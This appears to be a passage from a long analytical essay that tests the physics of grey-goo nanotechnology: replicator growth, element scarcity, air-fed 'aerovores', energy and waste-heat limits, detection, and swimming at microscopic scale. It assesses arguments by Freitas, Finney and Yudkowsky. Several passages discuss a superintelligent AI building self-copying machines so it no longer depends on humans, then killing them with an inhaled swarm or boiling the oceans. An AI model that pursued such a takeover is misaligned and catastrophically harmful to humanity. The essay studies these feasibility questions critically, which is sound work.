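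A population of self-copying machines can grow quickly even if many of them fail. If three in ten of Freitas's machines, old and new, failed in every round, the population would still grow by a factor of 1.4 each time and would consume the biosphere in a little over six hours. Growth stops only if at least half the population fails in each round. Bacteria suffer losses on that scale, partly from viruses, which outnumber the small bacteria in seawater by about thirty to one by Freitas's figures. But no virus attacks diamond machines, and nothing has evolved to eat them.

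Bacteria copy themselves quickly but haven't consumed the Earth, which is good evidence that fast copying isn't enough to do it. This is weaker evidence that a new kind of replicator would fail for the same reasons. A replicator with no natural enemies would escape one of the main checks on microbes, at least at first, but it would still have to find every element it is made of.

### The shortage of sulphur

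Freitas compared the composition of three published designs for nanobot parts (a motion controller, a gas pump and a gear) with that of the matter a replicator would find around it. He used the human body to represent living matter in general.

| Element | Share of the designs | Share of the human body | Share of the Earth's crust | Copying time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 4–7% | 61% | 47% | 1 |
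| Hydrogen | 0.6–1.4% | 10% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Silicon | 4–53% | 0.03% | 28% | 1–2 |
| Carbon | 20–58% | 23% | 0.03% | 1–3 |
| Phosphorus | 0–9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | up to 13 |
| Nitrogen | 4–25% | 1.3% | 0.005% | 3–19 |
| Fluorine | 0–0.8% | 0.004% | 0.03% | up to 26 |
| Sulphur | 4–8% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 19–41 |

The last column is the share the machine needs divided by the share in whichever source is richer. Sulphur is the worst case. It makes up as much as 8 per cent of a design but only 0.2 per cent of a body, so a replicator would have to process about 41 kilograms of living matter to get enough sulphur for one kilogram of machine. If each copy took 41 times as long, the three hours would become just over five days.

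Scarce elements would also limit the total mass of machines that could be built from living things alone. On these figures, all the sulphur in the biosphere would be enough for roughly a tenth of the mass of machines in the main calculation, if they used the design that needs the most sulphur. This limit offers little reassurance, because the machines would reach it only after taking apart every living thing.

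A designer could also avoid the problem by using less sulphur. Freitas described the designs as primitive and expected careful choices to ease the shortages of phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine. His table shows that a particular machine would copy itself slowly, and it rules out some careless designs but not replicators in general.

The variety of the food may be a bigger difficulty than its composition. An omnivorous replicator would need different tools to break down wood, bone, shell and leaves, because they are chemically very different. Freitas thought that the highest near-term risk might come from a much simpler machine that ate a single uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. He estimated the world's road asphalt at about 3 × 10¹³ kilograms, or 0.6 per cent of the mass of living things. A replicator that ate only asphalt would be a disaster for transport,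 but it could not feed on anything beyond the roads.

### Machines that live on air

Freitas's aerovores are much harder to dismiss, because they wouldn't need to digest anything. These dust-sized machines would float in the air, run on sunlight and take all their material from the air. They would consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen (CHON). Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria" are supposed to work the same way.

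Freitas imagined a sphere that was 62 per cent carbon, 28 per cent nitrogen, 8 per cent oxygen and 2 per cent hydrogen by weight. He assumed that a tenth of its surface could capture gas molecules, and that a molecule would stick once in every hundred collisions. Air is mostly nitrogen and oxygen, so the sphere would collect enough of each in about a second. Carbon would take much longer because air contains so little carbon dioxide. A sphere with a radius of one micrometre would need 12,300 seconds, or nearly three and a half hours, to collect enough for a copy. This time is proportional to the radius, because smaller spheres have more surface area per unit of mass. A separate estimate based on sunlight gave 11,000 to 53,000 seconds for the same sphere.

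The machine needs shielding from ultraviolet light, which limits how small it can be. Freitas assumed that a single broken bond in the machinery would disable it, so he wrapped a core 59 nanometres in radius in about 215 nanometres of graphite. This brings the total radius to 275 nanometres, with the working parts taking up 1 per cent of the volume. He gave the machine a copying time of 2,750 seconds, about 46 minutes.

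Starting from one such machine, the population would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and practically all of it after 2.0 days. That would leave three and a half hours to respond after the first 1 per cent was blocked. The machines would then shade one another, and exponential growth would end. At the steady rate that followed, they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the atmosphere.

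The two-day figure is optimistic even on Freitas's own terms. It again depends on new parts starting work immediately. If each machine had to be complete before it started work, the sky would go dark after about 2.9 days. The copying time of 2,750 seconds is also slightly shorter than either of his estimates for a machine of that size. At the slow end of the sunlight estimate, copying would take about 14,600 seconds and the whole process eleven days, or longer once nights are counted. Even so, a replicator that took a month to black out the sky would be nearly as frightening as one that took two days.

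Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cite this calculation as showing that machines living on air and sunlight could darken the sky in under three days "while also consuming the entire biosphere". The claim about the biosphere goes beyond what Freitas calculated. His aerovores take carbon from the air rather than by eating plants, though they could kill plants by depriving them of light and carbon dioxide.

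Yudkowsky and Soares argue more convincingly in a footnote that the thick shield rests on a false assumption, that a single radiation hit must disable a machine. By Freitas's scaling, the bare core would copy itself in about ten minutes and darken the sky in about eleven hours. Other assumptions of his bias the estimate toward faster copying, and they conclude that his figures give neither an upper nor a lower limit. They guess that consuming the biosphere, starting from a single replicator, might take anywhere from three hours to thirty days, but almost surely not three years.

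All of this depends on whether anyone could build a replicator out of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen (CHON). Freitas said this would be very difficult but possible in theory. As evidence, he cited the motion controller, one of the three designs, which is already 91 per cent CHON by weight. The gas pump and the gear are only 37 and 30 per cent CHON, because more than half of each is silicon.

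After reading the paper, the programmer Hal Finney thought aerovores would be "an amazingly virulent threat" if they could exist, but he called it "pretty questionable" whether they could (Finney 2000, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to a mailing list). He wrote that most of the larger designs needed some heavier atoms, and that the methods in *Nanosystems* for building them often used other elements as well.

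The second of these objections is stronger than the first. A designer might find a way to make a gear without silicon, but every new aerovore would also need its own set of the tools that build the gear. CBN's successful tool contained germanium, and the shorter-legged one with carbon in place of the germanium never released its cargo. The company tested that one only on bare silicon, so a CHON tool may still be possible, but nobody has demonstrated the one an aerovore would need.

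Finney also objected to the defence Freitas proposed, which was to send up swarms of machines that did not copy themselves, in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites. They would stretch an extremely fine net around the Earth and pull it down through the atmosphere in about a day. Finney pointed out that somebody would also have to check the lungs of every animal, and start all over again if any aerovores escaped. He ended by hoping that CHON replicators were impossible. He was right to worry about escapes, because at Freitas's copying rate, even if the net missed only one aerovore in a billion, the survivors would multiply enough to blacken the sky again in 16 hours, less time than one sweep takes.

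### Algae as an existence proof

Yudkowsky thinks copying matters because an AI would need it to survive without people. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *why yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, he argued that a superintelligence would not want to kill the people who kept its computers running until it had its own manufacturing. Something that copied itself and built computers would provide this, unlike a pandemic.

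He cites pond algae, a simpler version, as evidence that such a thing can exist. Yudkowsky and Soares describe algae as solar-powered factories about a micrometre wide that copy themselves. Many strains double in ten to twenty hours, and one recently developed strain takes just over two. Their ribosomes can assemble any protein from a list of instructions, and proteins make materials that aren't protein, such as wood and bone. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an engineer who understood ribosomes well enough could use them to make tools, use those to make better tools, and eventually build machines out of much stronger materials.

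Algae prove that a microscopic self-replicator is physically possible. They also show that one can run on sunlight and take nearly all of its mass from air and water.

But algae show only that the properties they have can occur together. They are soft, they need water, and they can't live on carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone, since their DNA contains phosphorus and their photosynthesis depends on magnesium and iron. A tree makes most of its wood from air, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, but it takes the rest from the soil. Yudkowsky's nanobot has to be as tough as diamond, live on air and copy itself about as fast as a microbe. No organism comes close to combining these properties, so anyone arguing that the nanobot is feasible needs other grounds.

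Yudkowsky and Soares reply that living things are a poor guide to what is possible, because evolution is a poor designer. A mutation that gives a 3 per cent advantage has a 94 per cent chance of dying out, and if it does spread through a population of 100,000, it takes 768 generations on average. Improvements that need several changes at once are much harder to find. If five genes are useful only together, and each is present in a tenth of the population, one individual in 100,000 has the full set, and its offspring will probably lose it again. This may be why the nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs all the way down the neck and back up. On their account, life relies on proteins for a similar reason. Weak forces hold a folded protein together, so a random mutation often produces something slightly different that still works. With stiff, tightly bonded molecules, that would happen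 less often, and evolution would get stuck.

This is a good explanation of why evolution could have failed to produce a design, but it doesn't show that such a design is possible. The figures also suit large animals better than microbes, which exist in vastly greater numbers and can go through many generations in a day. Far more variants have arisen among bacteria than among giraffes, although greater numbers don't help much with a design that is useless until it is complete.

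Yudkowsky and Soares mention aircraft that carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds, and transistors that switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. These are fair examples of engineering outperforming biology, but neither aircraft nor transistors copy themselves. Aircraft come from factories with thousands of suppliers, and transistors from some of the most complicated factories ever built. Engineers haven't yet matched a bacterium's ability to copy itself. The record of technology therefore supports the idea of a stronger nanobot much better than one that copies itself.

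### Would a working replicator be a cell?

The most detailed objections on the chemistry come from a blogger who writes as bhauth, whose sharpest disagreement with Yudkowsky is over whether living things could make diamond. Yudkowsky wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he saw little reason to think it physically difficult for enzymes to do so. He suggested that three things might have had to go right at once, and that evolution never hit on all three. In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, bhauth called this "very wrong".

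Enzymes would struggle to build diamond because of how its carbon atoms bond. Enzymes routinely join carbon atoms, but they rely on neighbouring groups of atoms to steady the molecule partway through the reaction, and often on a temporary double bond. A carbon atom inside diamond has four carbon neighbours. Once three are in place, the atom can't form a temporary double bond, so adding the fourth requires a very reactive intermediate that an enzyme can't control. bhauth thinks that producing such intermediates takes extreme conditions inside a container far larger than a cell. On this view, animals have bones of calcium phosphate rather than diamond because calcium phosphate dissolves in water and proteins can carry it where it needs to go. One commenter who had expected enzymes to be able to make diamond conceded that it would be very hard, though he could still think of a few routes that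 might work.

bhauth also thinks that Yudkowsky sells evolution short. Where strength was useful, strong materials evolved, such as spider silk and the cellulose fibres in wood, which can beat steel for their weight. Yudkowsky counts only three cases in which life invented a freely rotating wheel, and takes this as a sign of how much evolution misses. bhauth lists many more rotating parts in cells, including some that unwind DNA, and argues that wheels are rare because proteins that flex back and forth usually do the job better.

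bhauth has a more general argument, which applies to any replicator, whether or not it contains diamond. A machine that feeds itself has to pick particular molecules out of a mixture and change them in particular ways, without setting off a hundred unwanted reactions. To hold one kind of molecule and ignore the rest, it needs a catalyst with the right groups of atoms in the right places, and that means a fairly large organic molecule. The catalyst has to change shape, both to grip its target and so that a reaction that releases energy can drive one that consumes it. Anything flexible enough for this at room temperature also shakes violently, so there is no point in mounting it on a rigid arm that is accurate to a fraction of a nanometre. It works best in water. And if a replicator needs enzymes, it also needs something like a ribosome to make them. By that stage the designer has reinvented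 the cell, and the robot arms have nothing left to do except make more robot arms.

This isn't true of all chemistry. CBN's rigid tools placed carbon on silicon without water or a flexible catalyst, so enzymes aren't the only way to control a reaction.

The CBN results do little to weaken it as an argument about replicators, however. The CBN tools were supplied ready-made and loaded with carbon, and each placed only one pair. A replicator would have to make its own tools from whatever material it took in and reload them millions of times. The reloading reactions that Freitas and Merkle calculated start from simple purified chemicals. Living things use enzymes to turn a leaf, or even ordinary air, into such chemicals, and nobody has shown how a dry machine could do this in a space less than a micrometre across.

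One reader answered bhauth by suggesting that the two approaches be combined, since biology might be the quickest way to grow and dry machinery can make things that biology can't. Wet cells would take in food and multiply, while dry devices would handle a few critical steps or produce valuable goods such as computers. The same reader complained that bhauth changes one thing at a time and finds that it creates a new problem, when a clever designer would change several things together. For example, a machine could send power into a sealed vacuum chamber by electricity or a moving rod, so it would not need to pass energy-carrying molecules through the wall.

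This reply is sensible, and probably the best answer to the claim that advanced nanotechnology would be pointless, but it helps the case for the swarm less than it might seem to. If the cells do the multiplying and the dry devices are only a product, the part that spreads is an engineered microbe, with a microbe's growth rate and nutrient needs. If every cell has to build a diamond workshop inside itself and pass it on to its descendants, the designer again has to connect wet chemistry to dry, and the extra construction takes time and material that a competing microbe would use to divide.

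Competition from ordinary life for the same food is a real obstacle, but not an absolute one. A commenter on bhauth's reply pointed out that an organism can be close to the best possible design of its kind and still lose to a different kind. Another reader imagined a photosynthetic bacterium with a rewritten genetic code. No existing virus could infect it, and evolution could hardly produce it, since the whole code would have to change at once. Mirror-image bacteria raise similar worries. Such organisms might do terrible damage, but they would still be made of protein and need phosphorus and iron. Freitas used the name "green goo" for a limited form of ecophagy by living things, and a designer who wanted a replicator soon would find it much easier to start with a living organism than with a diamond machine.

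## Energy supply and waste heat

A replicator needs energy for every copy it builds, and much of that energy ends up as heat. The useful measure for such a small machine is power density, the power it uses or receives per unit of volume. Freitas estimated that proposed nanomachines would need 10⁵ to 10⁹ watts per cubic metre, compared with 10² to 10⁶ for living things. The figures for cells below come from Freitas's survey in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999). A picowatt is a trillionth of a watt.

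| | Power density (W/m³) | Power of one cubic micrometre |
|---|---|---|
| Typical human tissue cell | 3,800 | 0.004 picowatts |
| Honeybee flight muscle | 3.4 million | 3.4 picowatts |
| Proposed nanomachines | 100,000 to 1 billion | 0.1 to 1,000 picowatts |

A slow nanobot would need no more power for its size than an insect's muscle. The fastest would need about 300 times as much as honeybee muscle, which has the highest power density known in biology.

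A single nanobot could easily get rid of its heat. One that used 10 picowatts in water would warm its own surface by about three millionths of a degree. But a litre of such machines, packed solid, would give off 10 kilowatts, as much as five electric heaters. Several of the limits on energy likewise hardly matter for one machine but are serious for a swarm.

### Fuel, food and power from outside

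The simplest energy source for a nanobot is a tank of fuel. Freitas calculated that one cubic micrometre of chemical fuel, at a conservative 10 billion joules per cubic metre, would run a 10-picowatt nanobot for about 17 minutes. A good phone battery stores roughly a quarter as much energy per unit volume, so a battery the size of that tank would last about four minutes. Very small batteries usually store even less for their volume because the casing takes up more of the space.

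Seventeen minutes might be long enough for a medical task, but a replicator's fuel tank could not hold enough energy to build a copy. Drexler estimated that manufacturing in carbon-rich materials would use about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product if the designer made no special effort to save energy. A diamond cube one micrometre on each side weighs 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, so building it would take 35 times the energy in a fuel tank of the same size. Even at ten times that storage density, the highest Freitas considered possible, the tank would have to be three and a half times as big as the machine, so a replicator would have to take in more energy while it builds.

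Inside the body, a nanobot could burn glucose. According to Freitas, glucose could supply about 200,000 watts per cubic metre of blood if the machines took all of it on each one-minute circuit. Five litres of blood would then yield 1,000 watts, ten times what a resting person uses, and the person would soon run out of glucose. A modest population could run on much less. A trillion nanobots at 10 picowatts each would fill one cubic centimetre and use 10 watts in total. They would also need oxygen from the same blood. Hogg and Freitas (2009), in *Chemical Power for Microscopic Robots in Capillaries*, modelled this kind of power supply numerically to compare designs for medical robots.

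An external source could also power the nanobots. Freitas gives limits of about 20,000 watts per cubic metre for sound and 2,000 for electromagnetic waves, both below his range for nanomachines. A wire or fuel line could carry far more power, but nobody could run one to every nanobot in a swarm. Freitas's limits partly reflect patient safety, which an attacker would ignore. However, the attacker would need a powerful transmitter near every victim, and the transmitter might be a better weapon than the nanobots. Beamed power is much better suited to a hospital, where the patient lies still and the staff control the equipment.

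Outdoors, the richest energy source is living matter. Freitas estimated that vegetation on land holds about 100 megajoules per square metre, at least ten times what sunlight delivers to the same ground in an eight-hour day. Oxygen wouldn't run short, since burning the whole biosphere would use only 0.5 per cent of what the atmosphere contains. But wood releases just 19 megajoules per kilogram when it burns. At 100 megajoules per kilogram of machine, the swarm would have to burn about five kilograms of dry wood to build one kilogram of itself, not counting the carbon that goes into the structure. Freitas accepted that a swarm living on chemical energy alone might not be able to turn all the carbon into machines. The rest could go into the air as carbon dioxide.

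Rock is a much poorer source of energy. Natural radioactivity supplies less than 3 × 10⁻⁷ watts per cubic metre of the Earth's crust, hundreds of billions of times too little for even the slowest of the proposed machines. Most rock has already reacted with oxygen, so it contains little that can burn. A swarm might build with rock, but it would need energy from another source, which on the surface would mostly be sunlight.

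### What sunlight allows

Take the same diamond cube, lying in the open under an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, counting nights. Suppose that it converts 10 per cent of the light into useful energy and that building a copy costs 100 megajoules per kilogram. The time it needs to collect enough for one copy is

(10⁸ J/kg × 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg) ÷ (200 W/m² × 10⁻¹² m² × 0.1) ≈ 17,500 seconds,

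or just under five hours. That is faster than most algae, and nothing in the calculation is physically outlandish. The cube receives 200 picowatts of light and turns 20 of them into useful power. That is 20 million watts per cubic metre, which is comfortably inside Freitas's range.

Better engineering could shorten the time, but only up to a point. A machine that takes its carbon from the air has to turn carbon dioxide, which is carbon that has already burned, back into diamond. This requires at least about 33 megajoules per kilogram of diamond, whatever chemistry the machine uses. If it needed only this minimum and converted 30 per cent of the light, it could collect enough energy to make a copy of itself in about half an hour.

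The swarm could double every five hours only until the cubes covered the ground in a single layer, which weighs just 3.5 grams per square metre. Any cube added on top would shade another, so the total power would then depend on the area covered rather than the number of cubes. Each square metre of ground yields 20 watts of useful power, or 1.7 megajoules a day, enough to build about 17 grams of new machines. A good crop gains roughly as much per day in its growing season. Freitas's average for land plants works out at about 2 grams of dry matter a day, so the swarm would still grow several times faster than ordinary vegetation. It would need more than a year and a half to reach 10 kilograms per square metre, his figure for living matter on land.

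Freitas made a similar calculation for what he called "gray lichens", replicators made of silicon, aluminium, iron and other elements common in rock. He assumed stronger light, 30 per cent efficiency and coverage of all the land on Earth. The replicators would still need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of all living things, by which time they would have converted the top centimetre of every continent.

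Light therefore limits a swarm much more than a single machine. This is reassuring if the danger is that replicators will pile up in enormous quantities, but less so for Freitas's aerovores, replicators that use air as raw material, because they kill by blocking sunlight, which takes only a single layer.

### The heat of a global meal

A swarm that burned living things for fuel could use energy faster than sunlight supplies it, because it would release in a short time what plants had stored over many years. The planet can shed only so much extra heat without warming, and Freitas used this limit to calculate how fast a swarm could consume the biosphere.

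His starting point was that a planet at a steady temperature radiates as much power as it receives:

*P*<sub>sun</sub> + *P*<sub>swarm</sub> = 4π*R*²*εσT*⁴

Here *R* is the Earth's radius, *T* is the average surface temperature in kelvin, and *σ* is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated heat. The emissivity *ε* measures how well the surface radiates, and Freitas used 0.97, the value for soot. He took the power of sunlight as 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. The constants on the right multiply to about 2.8 × 10⁷, so the equation gives a temperature of 281 kelvin, or 8°C, without a swarm.

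If the swarm warmed the planet by 4°C, to 285 kelvin, the planet would radiate about 1.85 × 10¹⁷ watts. That is just under 10¹⁶ watts more than it would radiate without the swarm, and this difference is the most heat the swarm could release without exceeding that temperature. It is about 500 times the power that people use today.

Freitas then looked at the last copying cycle, in which half of the final population builds the other half. He put the heat from this cycle at 5 × 10²³ joules, assuming 100 megajoules per kilogram. Dividing the energy by the power gives a little over 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. If the swarm is allowed to run hotter, or if building takes less energy, the last cycle can be much shorter, as Freitas's rounded results show:

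| Average surface temperature | 0.1 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 14 hours | 2 months | 20 months |
| 300 K (27°C) | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 373 K (100°C) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

The left-hand column uses Drexler's theoretical minimum, which requires nearly every step of manufacturing to be reversible. Freitas knew of no design that could reach this minimum. The bottom row is a practical upper limit for a swarm that feeds on living things, because above the boiling point of water its food cooks and any chemistry that relies on liquid water stops.

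Heat begins to limit the swarm long before the last doubling. For machines that copy themselves in 100 seconds at 100 megajoules per kilogram, Freitas found that the 300-kelvin limit takes effect when the swarm reaches 0.001 per cent of the mass of living things. After that the swarm can add only a fixed mass per second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The last 17 doublings together take about seven months, roughly twice as long as the final one alone. By the same rule, the swarm that stays within 4°C would need about 40 months from the point where heat first slows it. Freitas's summary gives 20 months for the whole process, but that is the length of the last doubling alone.

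### Checking the 20 months

Two of Freitas's simplifications partly cancel each other. He ignored the greenhouse effect, which warms the planet, but he also assumed that the surface absorbs nearly all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, when about 30 per cent of it reflects back into space. His figure of 281 kelvin is close to the true average of about 288. He estimated that a more realistic emissivity would lengthen the last cycle by only about 40 per cent.

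The energy figure is a bigger problem. Getting 5 × 10²³ joules requires multiplying 100 megajoules per kilogram by the mass of the entire biosphere, which he put at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, even though he describes the swarm as having already eaten half of it. Elsewhere in the same paper, he says that burning every living thing would release only about 10²³ joules. A swarm that lives on biomass can't give off five times as much heat as its food contains.

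The biomass estimate is also out of date. Freitas started from 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon in living things. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) combined hundreds of studies and estimated half that, about 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, with an uncertainty of a factor of 1.7 either way. They double the carbon mass to get dry mass, which gives 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Freitas's larger total includes the water in living tissue, which provides no energy.

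Using the same limit of 4°C, the results are:

| Assumption | Heat released | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's original figures | 5 × 10²³ J | 20 months |
| His method with the newer carbon estimate | 2.4 × 10²³ J | 9 months |
| The newer dry mass, at 100 MJ/kg | 1.1 × 10²³ J | 4 months |
| The newer dry mass, burned completely at 19 MJ/kg | 2.1 × 10²² J | 25 days |

The last row gives the most heat that a swarm fuelled only by living things could release from everything it consumes, not just from what it consumes in the final cycle. Freitas's heat limit still applies, but at 4°C of warming it constrains such a swarm for about a month. A swarm that also used sunlight could build more machines. Using sunlight would add less heat than burning fuel for the same energy, because the ground would have absorbed most of that light anyway. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), a study of how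 much energy a civilisation can use before it overheats its planet, treats this saving as fairly modest and dependent on how much light the planet reflects.

Another objection is that the balance assumes all the extra heat escapes to space, when the oceans could absorb an enormous amount of it. Freitas calculated that the energy in the biosphere, spread evenly through the sea and land, would warm them by only about a hundredth of a degree. But he argued that the heat would not spread evenly, because the machines would be sitting on their food under a thin layer of still air, which conducts heat badly. If all the heat stayed in the swarm and its food, it would raise their temperature by about 5,000 degrees. With a centimetre of still air above them, machines that ate everything in about three hours would be some 7,000 degrees hotter than the air beyond that layer, though he admitted that the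 air would not stay still under those conditions. If they took six months, the difference would be about 4 degrees.

This local version of the argument is stronger because the planet's average temperature would respond slowly to a swarm that finished in a month. Under Freitas's assumptions about the air, and with the smaller energy figure, the swarm itself would be about 6 degrees warmer than its surroundings, which an infrared satellite should be able to detect. Machines that release heat on this scale could not finish in the three hours that simple doubling suggests, because they would burn the material they feed on.

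### Noticing and stopping

Freitas concluded that "all ecophagic scenarios examined appear to permit early detection by vigilant monitoring", and that defenders could therefore deploy effective countermeasures quickly. He did not conclude that replication is impossible or that a swarm would be slow. He recommended constant infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface by satellite, research on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial replicators that forage for themselves.

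Robert Freitas calculated that waste heat from a swarm on the seabed, where large deposits of methane could supply carbon, would become detectable once the machines weighed about 20,000 tonnes worldwide, less than a billionth of the carbon available to them. The calculation assumes that heat moves through the water only by conduction. Currents would mix the warm water with the cold, so the swarm could probably grow a good deal larger before anyone noticed.

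Hal Finney, a programmer who also doubted that aerovores could exist, sharply criticized the paper within weeks. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) welcomed the numbers but objected to the conclusions drawn from them. The 20-month figure applies to a swarm that limits its heat to avoid detection, but he thought it absurd that machines could eat the whole biosphere unnoticed, since people would see that New York had gone even if they measured no warming. He considered the seven-month version more plausible, but it also depended on an energy requirement of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler had meant that figure for systems whose designers weren't trying to save energy, as the designer of a stealthy weapon would. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the swarm would need about three weeks instead of seven months.

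Finney also complained that detecting the nanobots is not the same as defending against them. Freitas had sketched a protective system of some 10²¹ nanobots that would enter and inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney pointed out that this would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, while the attacking machines in Freitas's paper could not even match the efficiency of green plants.

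Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, replied the next day. He agreed that people would notice well before the end, and said that the paper was meant only to set limits. He did not change his view on efficiency. Cells move most of their molecules by diffusion, which is slow but produces little heat. A machine that grew faster than living things would have to transport molecules actively, which takes energy. He knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and highly efficient, and he expected early nanotechnology to be less efficient than biology, which has had billions of years to improve.

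Bradbury's argument is good against the 0.1-megajoule machines, which would have to work slowly to waste so little. It is weaker against Finney's figure of 10 megajoules, a hundred times Drexler's minimum. Finney supported his figure by noting that plants manage 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, but the comparison is shaky because that is roughly the energy a plant stores, not the heat it gives off. Dry wood holds 19 megajoules per kilogram and is about half carbon. Nobody had a working replicator to measure, and the question is still open.

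The two men disagreed less about defence than they seemed to. Bradbury thought the difference between seven months and 20 hardly mattered, because a prepared defence would take days or weeks to deploy and an unprepared world would probably lose either way. He expected the defenders to have an advantage, since destroying a complicated machine takes much less energy than building one. But he conceded that without adequate preparation "we may be overwhelmed". Preparation matters more if the nanobots would finish feeding in about a month, because nobody could invent a defence in that time.

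Bill Joy, the computer scientist whose warnings about nanotechnology had helped prompt the paper, disliked the proposed shield almost as much as the threat it was meant to stop. Freitas and Merkle quoted his remark that such a shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it. They maintained that countermeasures were feasible but would take significant effort. They also quoted with approval a statement by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology that the laws of physics do not appear to rule out grey goo.

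These arguments all concern a swarm that eats the biosphere, but a swarm that only poisons people could be far smaller. Suppose every cubic metre of the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere held one nanobot the size of the diamond cube. A person breathes more than ten cubic metres of air a day, so almost everyone outdoors would soon inhale one. The whole swarm would weigh less than two tonnes, and building it at 100 megajoules per kilogram would take about 50 megawatt-hours, roughly what a large power station produces in three minutes. Its shadow and heat would be too slight to notice. The heat limit therefore doesn't rule out the attack that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and doubts about it have to rest on the other steps.

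### Could an AI boil the oceans?

At the end of the Sable story, one possible cause of human extinction is an AI that boils the oceans to cool its fusion reactors. Freitas's heat balance also applies here, with power stations in place of the swarm. At 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water, the planet would radiate about 5.4 × 10¹⁷ watts. Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, so the power stations would have to supply the other 3.7 × 10¹⁷, some 18,000 times the roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts people use now. That is also more than twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so solar panels on the ground couldn't provide it, and the AI would need fusion or energy sent down from space.

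Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, reached a similar figure while studying the energy demands of data centres. Their "Kelvin Limit" is the point at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to 373 kelvin. Assuming that 30 per cent of sunlight is reflected, they found that energy use could grow by a factor of about *e*¹⁰, or 22,000, before reaching this limit. At 15 per cent growth a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity demand, this would take 67 years. The calculation illustrates exponential growth and is not a forecast, since it requires the growth rate to stay the same despite every shortage of fuel, money and materials.

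Boiling the oceans away would first require warming them from about 4°C to 100°C, which takes some 5.5 × 10²⁶ joules. Reactors producing 3.7 × 10¹⁷ watts would need nearly 50 years to supply that much energy, even if none of the added heat escaped. Turning the water to steam would then take several times as much energy, and more powerful reactors, because at 100°C the planet would lose heat about as fast as the original ones could replace it.

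*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post on Nachtrieb and Smith's paper, points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable for humans long before its surface reached 100°C. By Freitas's energy balance, a thousandfold increase in energy use would warm the planet by about 8°C, and the extra water vapour would trap more heat on top of that. The scenario is physically possible, but it involves an AI that already controls an industry thousands of times larger than ours. The heat would be the same whether the AI had built that industry with nanobots or with ordinary factories.

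## Moving through air and water, and acting as a swarm

Crichton's swarm chases people across the desert, while Yudkowsky's drifts on the wind until somebody inhales it. Machines that small move very differently from birds or fish, which is a serious problem for a swarm that pursues people but much less of one for a swarm that drifts.

### Swimming in molasses

Anything that moves through a fluid meets two kinds of resistance. It has to push the fluid aside, which is hard because the fluid has inertia, and it has to shear the fluid, which is hard because the fluid is sticky, or viscous. The Reynolds number is the ratio of the first effect to the second:

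Re = *ρvL*/*η*.

Here *ρ* is the density of the fluid, *η* its viscosity, *v* the speed of the object and *L* its size. An aircraft has a Reynolds number of around 100 million, so inertia dominates. In *Life at Low Reynolds Number* (1977), the physicist Edward Purcell put a human swimmer at about 10,000, a guppy at about 100 and a swimming microbe at 0.0001 or less. A nanobot one micrometre across, flying at 5 centimetres a second, would have a Reynolds number of about 0.003.

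At such low Reynolds numbers, an object has practically no momentum. Purcell calculated that a microbe swimming at 30 micrometres a second would coast for only 0.01 nanometres after it stopped pushing, less than a tenth of the width of an atom. A man would face comparable conditions if he swam in molasses without moving any part of his body faster than a centimetre a minute. Objects coast farther in air than in water, but the diamond nanobot would still coast only about half its own length.

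Some ways of swimming don't work at microscopic scale. A scallop opens its shell slowly and shuts it fast, and the jet of water from the fast stroke drives it along. If the scallop were the size of a microbe, the speed of each stroke would make no difference, and closing the shell would exactly undo the movement produced by opening it. Purcell showed that this applies to any stroke that goes through a sequence of shapes and then reverses it. Inertia is negligible at this size, and without the inertia terms, the equations of fluid flow don't contain time. The distance a swimmer covers therefore depends only on the sequence of shapes its body goes through, so reversing the sequence takes it back to where it started.

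Purcell's result rules out a stiff paddle on a single hinge, but it doesn't rule out a swimming nanobot. A swimmer with two hinges can move them in turn, a flexible oar bends one way on the first half of the stroke and the other way on the second, and a bacterium turns a corkscrew-shaped tail. The result also applies only to ordinary fluids such as air and water. Many body fluids become thicker or thinner depending on how fast they are stirred, and engineers have built a scallop smaller than a millimetre that swims in a fluid of this kind.

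The corkscrew is very inefficient, however. Purcell estimated that a bacterium's motor uses about a hundred times the power needed to tow the cell. Bacteria can sustain this because they swim slowly, using about half a watt per kilogram. Freitas considered rigid wings and jets usually unsuitable for micrometre-sized fliers and suggested flexible oars, corkscrews and similar devices instead. A sleeker body would not help much. A tuna's shape gives it about a tenth of the drag of a sphere of the same size, but Freitas pointed out that the kinds of drag this shape reduces hardly matter at the micrometre scale.

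Swimming barely increases how fast a microbe collects food from the water around it. Food molecules reach the microbe by diffusion, and it carries the nearest layer of water along as it moves. Purcell calculated that it would have to swim at 700 micrometres a second, more than twenty times its usual speed, to collect 10 per cent more food. Bacteria swim to find places where food is more plentiful. A replicator living in water would face the same limit, so a faster motor would do little to shorten its copying time.

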